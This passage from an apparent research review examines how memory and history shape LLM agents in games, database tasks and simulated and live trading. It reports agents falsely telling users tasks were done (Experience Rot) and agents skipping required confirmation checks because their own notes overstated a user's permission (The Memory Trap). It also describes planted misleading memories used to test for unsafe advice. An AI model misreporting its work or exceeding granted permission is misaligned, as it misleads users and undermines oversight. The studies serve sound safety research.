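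The same models did worse when they faced a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. When the record showed only the partner's own games, the average score fell from 1.49 points with two visible rounds to 1.42 with four. When it also covered the partner's earlier opponents, the average fell from 1.54 to 1.41. Across the games, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

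*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers and generations play competitive games in similar ways but differ in how much they cooperate. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared open models with people. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time and several models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. Both players had memory in the games with fixed partners, but when partners changed, the models had memory and their opponents didn't, so the study can't separate the effect of memory from that of keeping the same partner.

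### Defection and caution about risk

Defecting after a betrayal can be a sensible response to evidence, even though it may look like caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round whatever the partner does, so even an agent that doesn't mind risk has a reason to defect.

The long run gives a better test. If two agents have been defecting for some time, an agent that tries cooperating once loses 100 points in that round. If its partner responds by cooperating from then on, the agent gains 100 points in each later round. When the game has a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, the agent can expect 99 more rounds, for a total gain of 9,900 points. An attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of working. An agent that never tries is either nearly certain that its partner won't respond, too cautious, or repeating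 its earlier choices. The cooperation rates don't show which explanation is correct.

In the trust game, one player does have a safer option, which is to defect. Cooperating earns this player 10 points if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects, while defecting earns 6 or 4. Leaving future rounds aside, cooperating earns more on average only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. If the partner keeps cooperating at a recent rate of one round in ten, cooperating earns an average of 1 point and defecting earns 4.2. Defecting would therefore suggest caution only if the partner usually cooperated.

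The agents' reasoning shows little sign of growing fear. With 80 rounds of history instead of 2, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "risk" and "betray" slightly less often (12.9 per thousand words, down from 14.4), and its use of cooperative words fell by more than half. These counts fit a loss of trust better than a rise in caution, although an agent's words are an unreliable guide to why it acts.

The stag hunt tests caution more directly. A stag is worth more than a hare, but hunting it is risky because both hunters must try, whereas either can catch a hare alone. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, the average payoff rose from 3.67 points in a single game to 4.79 when the same players met repeatedly and saw the last three rounds, close to the 5 points that two stag hunters earn. The short history may have made the agents more willing to take a worthwhile risk, but the prospect of future rounds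 could also have encouraged them.

Results from these games don't apply directly to betting. Refusing to play a slot machine doesn't change its odds, but a partner that sees repeated defections has a reason to defect too. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to defect can therefore cause it to do so.

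## Agents that repeat their own past actions and errors

Even without another player, an agent's past choices can affect its later ones, because the harness puts its earlier outputs back into the prompt. If the agent stores cases, the prompt for a new task includes a similar past task and the agent's own answer as an example. An agent with a continuous transcript has all its earlier replies in the prompt, relevant or not. Either agent may repeat what worked or repeat a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with correct answers, such as database queries and sums, where repeated mistakes are easy to identify.

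### How one wrong record spreads

Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and its harness stores every question with the code used to answer it. Someone asks how many patients had pneumonia in March. The agent's code counts admissions instead of patients, so a person admitted twice is counted twice, and the harness stores the code despite the error.

When a question about April arrives, the harness retrieves the March question as the closest match and puts it in the prompt with its code. The agent reuses the code, changing only the month, so it repeats the mistake. The harness stores this answer too. By May, the agent sees two examples with the same mistake, which makes it look like the usual method.

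Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how agents that write general rules can repeat their errors. A bad rule leads to a bad action, the harness stores the action, and the agent later derives the same rule from it. Deleting the original rule wouldn't remove this copy. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from work done under a failure-linked rule were more likely than other rules to be linked to failures themselves. But harder tasks could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the errors were inherited.

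### Choosing what to store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that learn from stored cases. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent began with 100 or 180 cases, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. One of these, the strict rule, stored an answer only if it passed a comparison with the known correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

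| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only correct answers (strict) | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing, even though storing everything gave them more than ten times as many cases to draw on. EHRAgent's accuracy was 13 percent when it stored everything, so nearly nine in ten of its new records were wrong. The CIC-IoT agent's performance hardly changed under any rule for what to store.

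Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Stronger evidence comes from a test with AgentDriver, in which the researchers retrieved the same cases as before but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct paths. Performance improved at once, so errors in the stored answers had been hurting it. The gap between using the original and corrected answers widened over time when the harness stored everything or whatever a language model approved, as error propagation predicts. With strict selection, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

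Other records do harm because they look relevant but are poor guides to the current task, which the researchers call misaligned experience replay. They tried deleting records that the agent had used several times with poor results. When the harness judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy to 42.7 percent for EHRAgent, 51.8 percent for AgentDriver and 67.7 percent for CIC-IoT. When a language model judged the results, accuracy for CIC-IoT fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, so deleting records helps only if the harness can correctly identify the bad ones.

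### Copying in newer models

Xiong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and checked some results on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, and reported that these also follow their own experience. Each agent completed a task with a calendar, a to-do list or a mail service, and then received another task of the same kind. In some runs, the researchers changed one detail of the service between the two tasks without announcing it. For example, priority 1 might change from meaning most urgent to meaning least urgent.

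When the documentation gave the permitted numbers but not their meaning, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63 percent of the time. Agents with still-valid experience always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 23 percent of the time. Strict selection would not have prevented these failures, because the stored action was correct when the agent took it.

Agents often missed changes that were visible in the prompt. In one test, the calendar service renamed a field from "attendees" to "guests", and the tool's description listed the new name. With changes of this kind, agents with outdated experience succeeded 49 percent of the time, compared with at least 88 percent for agents with none. At most 6 percent of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done.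 Agents also copied good habits from their history. When the researchers wrote a history that included a step checking the result, agents repeated the check, and most of the harm disappeared.

Rewriting memories can introduce errors even when the original experience is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles and had it update its written lessons after each one. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5 percent with no memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten passes. On a set of 19 puzzles, it kept a perfect score when it summarised all the solutions together, but fell to 52.6 percent when it revised its lessons after every puzzle.

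Stronger models showed a similar decline when they managed their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 percent with it and ended at 68 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48 percent. The drop from the best score exaggerates the decline, since the best score is partly luck. But GPT-5.5 also ended 10 points below its score without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above where it started.

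Memory often improves an agent's performance despite these errors. Wang and colleagues tested three open models on household, shopping and science tasks. Average success was about 41 percent for a basic agent without memory, 49.0 percent with stored rules and 53.5 percent with stored records of past attempts. It reached 59.9 percent when the agent could write rules for the current task and discard them afterwards.

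In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), GPT-5.5 learned that one approach to a sorting problem scored poorly, but returned to it after the researchers erased that memory. In other cases, memory kept an agent committed to a wrong conclusion it had reached too early.

### Errors in a continuous transcript

An agent with a continuous transcript sees its earlier errors without having to retrieve them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how such errors affect later accuracy, using a simple addition task. Each word in a list stood for a number between −99 and 99, and the model had to keep a running total as words arrived. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

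A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. For example, if the model's last answer was 48 instead of 45 and the next word was worth 7, 55 counted as correct. A fall in accuracy therefore meant the model was making new mistakes.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. When the history had no errors, larger models stayed more accurate as it grew longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models became less accurate when the history contained errors.

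Reasoning before answering solved the problem in this task. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't mention their earlier answers, so they may have recalculated the total from the words. Their training may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

Gemma3 12B, working without reasoning, also stayed accurate for longer when it could see fewer past turns. A shorter window suits this task because the model needs only the last total and the next number. An agent estimating the odds of a slot machine would lose useful evidence if its window were shortened.

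Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20 to 48 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because errors in a series may share a common cause rather than each causing the next.

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, number the entries in a ledger without reasoning, then added ten to the number in its history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, it recovered within two steps in all 20.

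Agents may also repeat an action after seeing it fail, much as the MindGym agents repeated choices that no longer made sense. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes research agents that kept opening pages from their own searches even though the summaries showed that the results were irrelevant. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this behavior, because agents in *DeLoop* (2026) still got stuck in loops when they had summaries designed to preserve their past actions.

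### Removing an error from the record

Errors in an agent's history can cause more errors, but removing them from the history may not undo their consequences. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused planning tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

The new agent got 66 percent of upcoming items right when a truthful note identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51 percent when the note was neutral. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the first agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan. This lowered the share of correct items from 50 to 44 percent, probably because the new agent thought the work was done. The truthful note also told the agent that something needed fixing, so honesty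 may explain only part of the improvement.

Similarly, a trading agent whose harness deletes a bad trade from its memory still holds the position, but may no longer know why.

### Memories that lead to unsafe advice

Even a true memory can support bad advice. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a mixture of sound and misleading memories and asked them for advice. They wrote the misleading memories with the help of a language model, often by leaving out a warning or treating one success as a general rule. The 108 test cases covered seven areas, including health, privacy and finance.

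| Mistake | Example of the resulting advice |
|---|---|
| Treating past profits as proof of a strategy | A technology fund did well last year, so keep building on it |
| Treating past risk-taking as ability to bear risk | You held on through earlier falls, so a fund with triple leverage could suit you |
| Applying old market conditions to the present | A bond fund has worked since 2016, so rely on it as a stable anchor |
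| Using outdated personal finances | You now have a baby, but keep investing $650 a month |
| Remembering successes better than failures | Your technology picks did well, so you have skill and can buy more |

When the models had these memories, a language model acting as judge rated 49 percent of GPT-5's first-round answers as unsafe, compared with 67 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 percent for GPT-4o. Without memory, Gemini's rate was 27 percent. These rates cover all seven areas, so they don't measure how often the models gave unsafe financial advice.

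Each test case had three rounds of related questions, and the harness stored the model's answer after every round. Averaged over the nine models, the unsafe rate was 76 percent in the first round and 75 percent in the third, so storing the models' answers did not make their advice steadily less safe. When a simulated user praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, the third-round rate was 86 percent. The feedback seems to have caused this higher rate more than the growing memory did.

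The benchmark also includes 83 tasks in which agents use tools, for example to send messages or share documents. The memories made little difference in these tasks. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 78 to 89 percent over the three rounds without memory and from 77 to 89 percent with it, so the later tasks may have been harder to do safely.

Giving Gemini tools to correct its memories and search the web lowered its first-round rate on the advice questions from 67 to 19 percent. Agents can therefore reject many misleading memories if they have a way to check them.

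The misleading memories in MemEvoBench were planted by researchers, but Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that agents also write misleading memories themselves. Users asked Claude models to stop requesting confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old file. The models wrote notes about this and later saw them during simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company's payments go.

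Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on task type. Raw transcripts of the same chores usually did less harm. Of 599 notes the researchers rated, 93 percent covered more than the user had allowed. A trading agent that stores rules for itself could make the same mistake by turning advice about one trade into a standing policy.

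Notes can also make agents too critical. After users described being hurt by uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to find flaws that weren't there in about 60 percent of sound arguments, up from 1 percent. How a note affects an agent's caution therefore depends on the experience that prompted it.

### What this could mean for repeated bets

None of these experiments had agents place repeated bets, so applying their results to gambling requires inference. Strict selection worked for Xiong and colleagues because they knew the correct answers, but a gambling agent's harness may record only whether the agent made money, which doesn't show whether its bets were sensible.

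The earlier bet had a 30 percent chance of returning three times the stake, so the best stake was zero. Suppose the harness stored only profitable rounds, and an agent that didn't know the odds saw six of them. If it started by treating every chance of winning as equally likely and took the six records as a fair sample, it would estimate its chance of winning at 7/8 and, using Kelly's formula, stake 81 percent of its balance. If the harness stored only losses, as warnings, the agent would refuse even good bets. Deleting records after a few poor results could have an effect like the hot stove effect, because a good strategy with an unlucky start would disappear from memory.

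Copying earlier bets could also increase or reduce risk. An agent with a history of small bets may keep betting small. During a losing streak, an agent that repeats the same dollar bet stakes a growing share of its remaining money, so it will look like it is chasing losses, as the slot machine player did. An agent that instead repeats the same share of its money will bet fewer dollars each time.

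Reasoning may protect a gambling agent less than it protected the models adding numbers. Those models could work out the total without looking at their earlier answers, but an agent that doesn't know the odds has to look at past results, which usually appear beside its past bets. A harness could show which machine the agent played and whether it won, but leave out how much it bet. The agent would keep its evidence about the odds without seeing a pattern of bet sizes to continue.

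## Trading and business agents in simulated and live markets

Unlike agents that query databases or do addition, trading agents repeatedly make decisions about money, and many of them keep a memory. Their results are harder to interpret than a gambling agent's, though. A gambling agent's stake shows directly how much risk it took, but a trading account's value also depends on the market. One agent can lose less than another because it judged the market better or just because it held smaller positions.

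### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent ordered goods by email, stocked the machine and set prices, for up to 2,000 messages. In most runs, the agent saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save notes in a scratchpad and two databases with no size limit.

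In a separate test, GPT-4o mini ran the business with 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. Agents with longer histories did worse. Agents used the note-taking tools about equally often at all three lengths, so those with short histories didn't compensate by taking more notes. But each length had only five runs. At 30,000 tokens, only two of the five made money, so one more success or failure could have changed the result.

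A long history may have hurt the agents by keeping their mistakes in context. Suppliers emailed a delivery date, and agents often assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning when they would arrive later in the day. The agents then tried and failed to stock the machine, and many never recovered. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and wrote again every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Each email was a more extreme version of the last, as one would expect if the model was continuing the pattern in its context. With a shorter history, the accusation would leave the context sooner, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this explanation.

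One study tested whether agents failed when their history reached its size limit. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day the history became full, so the study concluded that long inputs alone can't explain the failures. Without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation would be 0.81. Even that may be weak evidence that a full history causes failure, because a model that uses fewer messages per day will reach both points later.

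This experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is mainly of historical interest. It also measures whether an agent can keep a business running, not how much risk the agent takes.

### Markets where the right price is known

Two studies placed agents in a simulated stock market used in research on price bubbles. In each round, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 unit of cash, averaging 0.7, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After the last round, every share converts to 14 units of cash. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 per round, a share is worth 14 throughout, but people in this market often pay much more.

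*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) filled each market with 20 copies of one model. After three practice rounds, each agent wrote a reflection that it could read during the 30 rounds that counted. It also saw past prices and its own trades, and it kept two files, one for plans and one for insights, which the harness passed from round to round.

The average price was 31.3 in 19 markets with human traders, but only 14.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.9 with GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a small bubble that burst, with an average price of 18.2. Keeping notes and a trading record therefore doesn't necessarily lead agents into a bubble.

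*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a similar market and found much larger differences between models. The price stayed close to 14 with DeepSeek V3, but was typically off by more than 10 units with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The newer Llama 3.3 70B priced shares almost correctly, so the bubbles were not a fixed trait of the Llama family.

The agents' forecasts followed recent prices. After a 10 percent rise in the latest round, their forecast return over the next ten rounds was about 6 percentage points higher. Price changes from earlier rounds had less influence, although the agents could see those too. An agent that saw only the current price couldn't project a trend. Price history can therefore lead an agent to buy more in a rising market, even if it has no record of its own wins and losses.

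Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents in the simulated market were more likely to sell when the latest price was above the average price they had paid, even after the analysis accounted for their price forecasts. The disposition effect resembles the break-even effect in gambling, because keeping a losing investment leaves money at risk and preserves the chance of breaking even.

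Some of this selling may have been sensible. Every agent began with four shares, and the analysis treated their true value, 14, as their purchase price. Until an agent bought more, it therefore counted as having a gain exactly when shares were overpriced, which is a good time to sell. The price forecasts don't remove this problem, because even an agent that expects the price to stay the same has a reason to sell above 14. A market in which the purchase price differed from the true value would give a clearer test.

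The agents updated their notes before making forecasts, and their forecasts were higher when the notes contained more words about buying than selling. The notes may have influenced the forecasts, or both may have followed from the same price history. Prompts written to suppress particular biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts written to strengthen those biases made bubbles larger.

Every agent in both groups of markets received past prices and its own notes. The results therefore show how agents trade with memory, but not how they would trade without it.

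### When the designers build in the caution

Some trading systems take less risk with memory because their designers programmed them to. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) introduces TradeArena, a testbed that records every step of an agent's decisions, and uses it to compare a signal-based trading strategy with and without memory. The version with memory is programmed to reduce its positions after recent drawdowns, rejected orders or risk warnings, and to increase them modestly after steady gains. Finding that it takes less risk after a loss would therefore only confirm that the code works.

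*TrustTrade* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that combines the judgements of several language models. Adding memory and reflection substantially reduced risk and slightly reduced returns. But the added component gives less weight to strategies whose recent results have worsened, so it is partly an instruction to cut back after losses. Memory and reflection were also added together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

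Xue's tests with language models give more evidence of how a model responds to its record. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made weekly decisions about trading a stock index, bitcoin and ether, using historical prices. Code called a risk gate checked every proposed trade and reduced or blocked those that broke the limits. Each prompt included feedback on the latest decisions and a summary of up to 52 earlier steps, with blocked trades, rejected orders and examples of failures.

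Xue also plotted how often the gate intervened over 52 decisions. If interventions become rarer as the record grows, the model may be learning from it, but a calmer market would have the same effect. Only a comparison with an agent that trades through the same weeks without the record could distinguish the two explanations.

Another of Xue's experiments comes closer to such a comparison by giving agents true risk reports, placebo reports or no reports. True reports improved calibration in some models and returns in others, but agents sometimes earned more over a short period with a placebo or no report. Placebo reports and false warnings of severe risk could also make agents excessively cautious, so an agent that becomes more careful after reading its history has not necessarily learned anything true about the market.

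### How much a stored lesson changes a decision

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) examines a further difficulty for agents that learn from their trades. Such an agent typically stores a lesson after a trade and judges it by how well later decisions turn out when the lesson is in the prompt. But most of the result comes from the market, so a lesson that the harness retrieves just before a rally will look good even if it made no difference.

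Wu and colleagues measured the difference by making the same decision several times. On every date, the harness retrieved four past experiences, and the model drafted a portfolio with each possible combination of them in the prompt, from none to all four. That gives 16 drafts, all of which face the same market. The researchers scored each draft by its return minus a penalty for volatility and calculated two numbers for each experience:

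```
contribution     = average score with it − average score without it
outcome credit   = average score with it
                 = average score of all drafts + contribution / 2
```

Suppose an experience always adds 0.2 points to the score. Its outcome credit is 5.1 on a date when the drafts average 5, and −4.9 on a date when they average −5. The agent would rate the experience as excellent on the first date and terrible on the second, though it helped equally on both.

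Something close to this happened on three sets of historical market data. Outcome credit correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score of a portfolio split equally among all available assets, used as a measure of the market, but only at −0.03 to 0.11 with the experience's actual contribution. Agents that judge their memories by results are therefore mostly recording whether the market was rising or falling at the time.

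In the same experiment, the retrieved experiences made a detectable difference to the outcome in only 2 to 4 of the 56 months on PortBench, where decisions are monthly. That is about what chance would produce. On InvestorBench, they made a difference on about 126 of 149 days, but experiences that had helped on earlier days did not reliably help on later ones. Every agent that learned from experience did worse on both benchmarks than an equal split among the assets.

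These figures indirectly test whether memory makes agents cautious. If stored experiences generally led the model to hold smaller positions, they would help when prices fell and hurt when prices rose, so their contribution should have a clear negative correlation with the market. The correlation was −0.07 on InvestorBench, where memory often mattered, and 0.02 on ClassAlloc, a third benchmark where memory made a detectable difference on most dates. Some experiences may have made the model more cautious and others bolder, but there was no strong tendency in either direction. The harness limited holdings of risky assets, which would have hidden some changes.

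Wu and colleagues used the same idea to build an agent that acts on the estimated value of its experiences only after those estimates have predicted results on new dates. Until then, it stays close to a conservative portfolio such as the equal split. On PortBench and InvestorBench, it finished at most 2.2 percent below the equal split, while the best of the other agents that learned from experience finished 15 to 38 percent below.

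### Matched accounts in live markets

In a historical simulation, an agent can make many decisions for the same date, but a live test shows what happens as its own trades and lessons accumulate. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is the most direct live comparison. Live contests such as Alpha Arena and AI-Trader mainly compare how well models trade, so their rankings can't show the effect of memory unless the same model also trades without it.

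Zhao and colleagues ran five models from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Each account started with 10,000 simulated dollars, and the agents could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks at live prices. Every four hours, the agents could look up prices and news, run calculations and place several trades. If a memory agent tried to store a lesson nearly identical to an existing entry, the harness rejected it.

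Each arrow in the table goes from the account without persistent memory to the matched account with it. Tail loss is shown as a positive number, so a smaller number is better.

| Model | Entries stored | Maximum drawdown (%) | Tail loss (%) | Return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1.41 → 1.51 | 0.41 → 0.28 | 3.45 → 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 2.70 → 0.13 | 0.45 → 0.05 | −0.12 → 1.78 |
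| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 2.42 → 2.36 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 3.46 → 2.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | 4.31 → 1.01 | 1.10 → 0.27 | −2.07 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | 2.84 → 1.33 | 0.70 → 0.32 | 6.83 → 0.33 |

With memory, all five models had smaller tail losses, and all but GPT had a smaller maximum drawdown, although Gemini's improvements were tiny. The effect on returns varied far more. Grok's return was 2.9 percentage points higher with memory, and Qwen's was 6.5 points lower. Memory raised returns for the two models that had lost money without it and lowered them for the three that had made money.

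The models also used their memories differently. DeepSeek searched its memory 712 times and tried to add 55 entries, of which 41 remained. GPT searched 332 times but added only one entry. Gemini stored the most but scored lowest for using what it retrieved. Three language models gave these scores by checking samples of the agents' searches to judge whether the agent had searched at a sensible moment and whether the results had affected its decision.

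### Rules that saved money and rules that cost it

Zhao and colleagues describe three cases in which a stored rule seems to have guided a decision. In one, trading volume in the main cryptocurrencies was unusually low on May 7 and 8. DeepSeek's memory agent twice retrieved a rule to wait for volume to recover before buying, and it kept $9,330 in cash. The matched agent without memory held $6,711 in cash, along with bitcoin and two other currencies, and adjusted its positions for a rebound that did not happen.

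The second case compares two Grok agents on May 10, when bitcoin was close to $80,000. The memory agent found two rules for keeping its position small near a price that had been hard to pass. It kept about 20 percent of its account invested and $8,070 in cash. The other agent bought more bitcoin, and its cash fell from $5,200 to $2,078. Bitcoin's price then stayed about level before dropping on May 12.

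By May 13, DeepSeek's memory account was 185 dollars ahead of its matched account, and Grok's was 222 dollars ahead. These amounts overstate what the two decisions were worth because they include the effects of every other trade that month. DeepSeek's accounts differed by only about 190 dollars at the end of the experiment. The cases show that the agents read cautious rules and then acted cautiously, but not how much money the rules saved.

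In the third case, memory seems to have cost Qwen a profit. Solana, a cryptocurrency, had risen about 10 percent in a week, and the agent without memory began buying more of it on May 8. Its account grew from 10,504 to 10,758 dollars by May 12. The agent with memory kept its ether and did not buy into the rally, and its account grew only from 10,069 to 10,100 dollars. The 223-dollar difference in growth is about a third of the final gap between the two accounts. They were already 435 dollars apart before the rally, so this case does not explain most of Qwen's lower return with memory.

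The two rules Qwen retrieved are not equally cautious, although Zhao and colleagues present them as further examples of prudence. One is to keep a position that is losing 2 to 4 percent and wait for good news, as long as it uses no borrowed money. The other is to consider selling part of a position that has gained 3 to 8 percent when its price has risen very quickly. Together, the rules favor holding losses and taking gains early, which is the disposition effect. An agent that follows them may take less risk in a rally but may also keep a losing position too long.

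### Whether memory accumulates caution

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents use memory to accumulate experience in controlling risk, which protects an account in flat or falling markets and limits its gains in rising ones. Smaller positions would produce much the same results. An agent that held half as much of each asset would have roughly half the drawdown and half the tail loss. With memory, Grok's tail loss fell by 75 percent and its drawdown by 77 percent, while Qwen's fell by 54 and 53 percent. If the agents had mainly invested less, we would expect the two measures to fall by nearly equal percentages, as they did here.

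The returns also fit this explanation in part. The five accounts' returns spanned 8.9 percentage points without memory and 1.8 points with it. Smaller positions bring both gains and losses closer to zero. But Grok and DeepSeek went from a loss without memory to a gain with it, which smaller positions alone can't explain, so those agents must also have chosen different assets or traded at different times. More than half of DeepSeek's gain came in a single measurement interval, when the account rose by over 1 percent.

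The study doesn't report how much each account had invested over the month, which would be the most useful figure for settling the question. It gives cash balances only in the case descriptions. Cash is an imperfect guide because the agents could borrow to trade cryptocurrency, so an account holding mostly cash could still have had a large position.

Agents with more stored lessons did not reduce their risk more, which is evidence against the idea that caution accumulates with experience. Gemini stored 93 lessons and barely changed, while Grok stored 12 and had the largest reduction in tail loss. How well an agent used its memory may matter more than how much it stored, since Grok had the highest score for using its lessons and Gemini the lowest. But GPT does not fit this pattern, as it had the second-highest score and the second-smallest reduction in tail loss. Grok also had the worst losses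 without memory, which left it the most room to improve.

GPT's result can hardly be called accumulation. Its cryptocurrency rule was to avoid buying bitcoin or ether near a recent high after a fast rise. Because the rule refers to a recent high and not a particular price, it continued to apply as the market rose, and in 88 percent of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, GPT judged that it didn't need to store anything new. They also describe a second GPT rule, which favours modest first purchases of technology stocks, although they count only one entry.

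A single rule that an agent retrieves repeatedly works much like a permanent line in its instructions. With this rule available, GPT's tail loss fell by about a third, but its drawdown rose slightly. A researcher could test whether memory contributed anything beyond the rule by putting the same sentence in the prompt of an agent without memory. If that agent took just as little risk, the effect would come from the advice rather than from the agent learning it.

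The timing of the differences doesn't clearly match the growth of the agents' memories either. Zhao and colleagues looked separately at the period from April 23, after the agents had had about ten days to build up lessons. DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini did better relative to their matches in this later period, as one would expect if the lessons became more useful. But the published returns imply that Gemini was already about 1.8 points behind its match by April 23, when it had had the least time to learn. GPT's disadvantage grew in the later period even though its memory did not. Changes in the market could explain both results, and so could chance, since each comparison uses only one pair of accounts.

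The agents' instructions may also have shaped what they stored. Under the basic prompt, their performance would be judged on measures of risk, and they were to avoid drawdowns above 5 percent and reduce risk after two losses in a row. An agent writing general rules under these instructions is likely to write cautious ones. Many of the stored rules, such as not chasing a rising price, are also common trading advice that a model could have written without any trading experience.

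Instructions can also strongly affect risk. In another part of the experiment, agents had no persistent memory but received a list of rules. The prompt called profit their primary mission, asked them to keep only 5 to 15 percent of the account in cash, and discouraged them from going two rounds without a trade. Maximum drawdowns were between 4.3 and 5.7 percent, compared with 1.4 to 4.3 percent under the basic prompt. GPT's drawdown rose from 1.4 to 5.2 percent, while memory changed it by only 0.1 points. For GPT, Gemini and Qwen, the new instructions changed drawdown more than memory did.

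The live accounts therefore give moderate evidence that these memory agents took less risk, but weak evidence that they learned to do so from their own experience. Whether memory reduces risk may depend mostly on what the agent writes down. For example, an agent whose instructions rewarded bold trades might fill its memory with rules for making more of them.

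## Confounds in comparing memory configurations

In Zhao and colleagues' trading experiment, the agents with memory also had two tools and some instructions that their matched agents lacked, and after the first few trades the two groups held different portfolios. Any of these differences could have lowered the memory agents' risk. Differences that accompany memory and could explain the result instead are called confounds.

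### Prompt length and content

Models can do worse on longer prompts even when the added text is irrelevant, so the length that a history adds to the prompt is a possible confound. In MindGym, Cao and colleagues found that the six-record window used only 9 percent of full history's prompt tokens but kept 79 percent of its gain in human-likeness. Summaries used 34 percent of the tokens, including those used to write them, and kept 90 percent of the gain. Most of the extra length therefore added little to human-likeness, but these figures don't show whether it did any harm.

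In MindGym, the comparison between the window and retrieval agents is largely free of differences in prompt length. Both agents receive up to six records, and for each model their average prompts differed by at most 12 tokens. Prompt length is therefore unlikely to explain the window agent's advantage over the retrieval agent in the N-back task.

Serval tested the effect of irrelevant text directly in the ledger task where Qwen3-8B numbers each entry. Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs of 400 entries. When Serval put irrelevant prose and invented codes before every entry, which made the prompt about 14 percent longer by step 100, the model lost count in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 on a second machine. The sums it calculated for each entry showed no clear change. Irrelevant text can therefore disrupt something a model carries forward from its own earlier answers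 while barely affecting what it works out from the current message.

A shorter list of codes that the model had already seen made it lose count much sooner than the longer addition did, at a median of step 18 instead of step 114. To test whether relevance mattered, Serval replaced those codes with ones that never appeared in the ledger, keeping the same format and position and matching the length to within 0.14 percent. The model lost count in 19 of 20 runs with each list. But the estimated ratio of the two error rates was 0.91, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 2.5, so relevance could have made a large difference in either direction.

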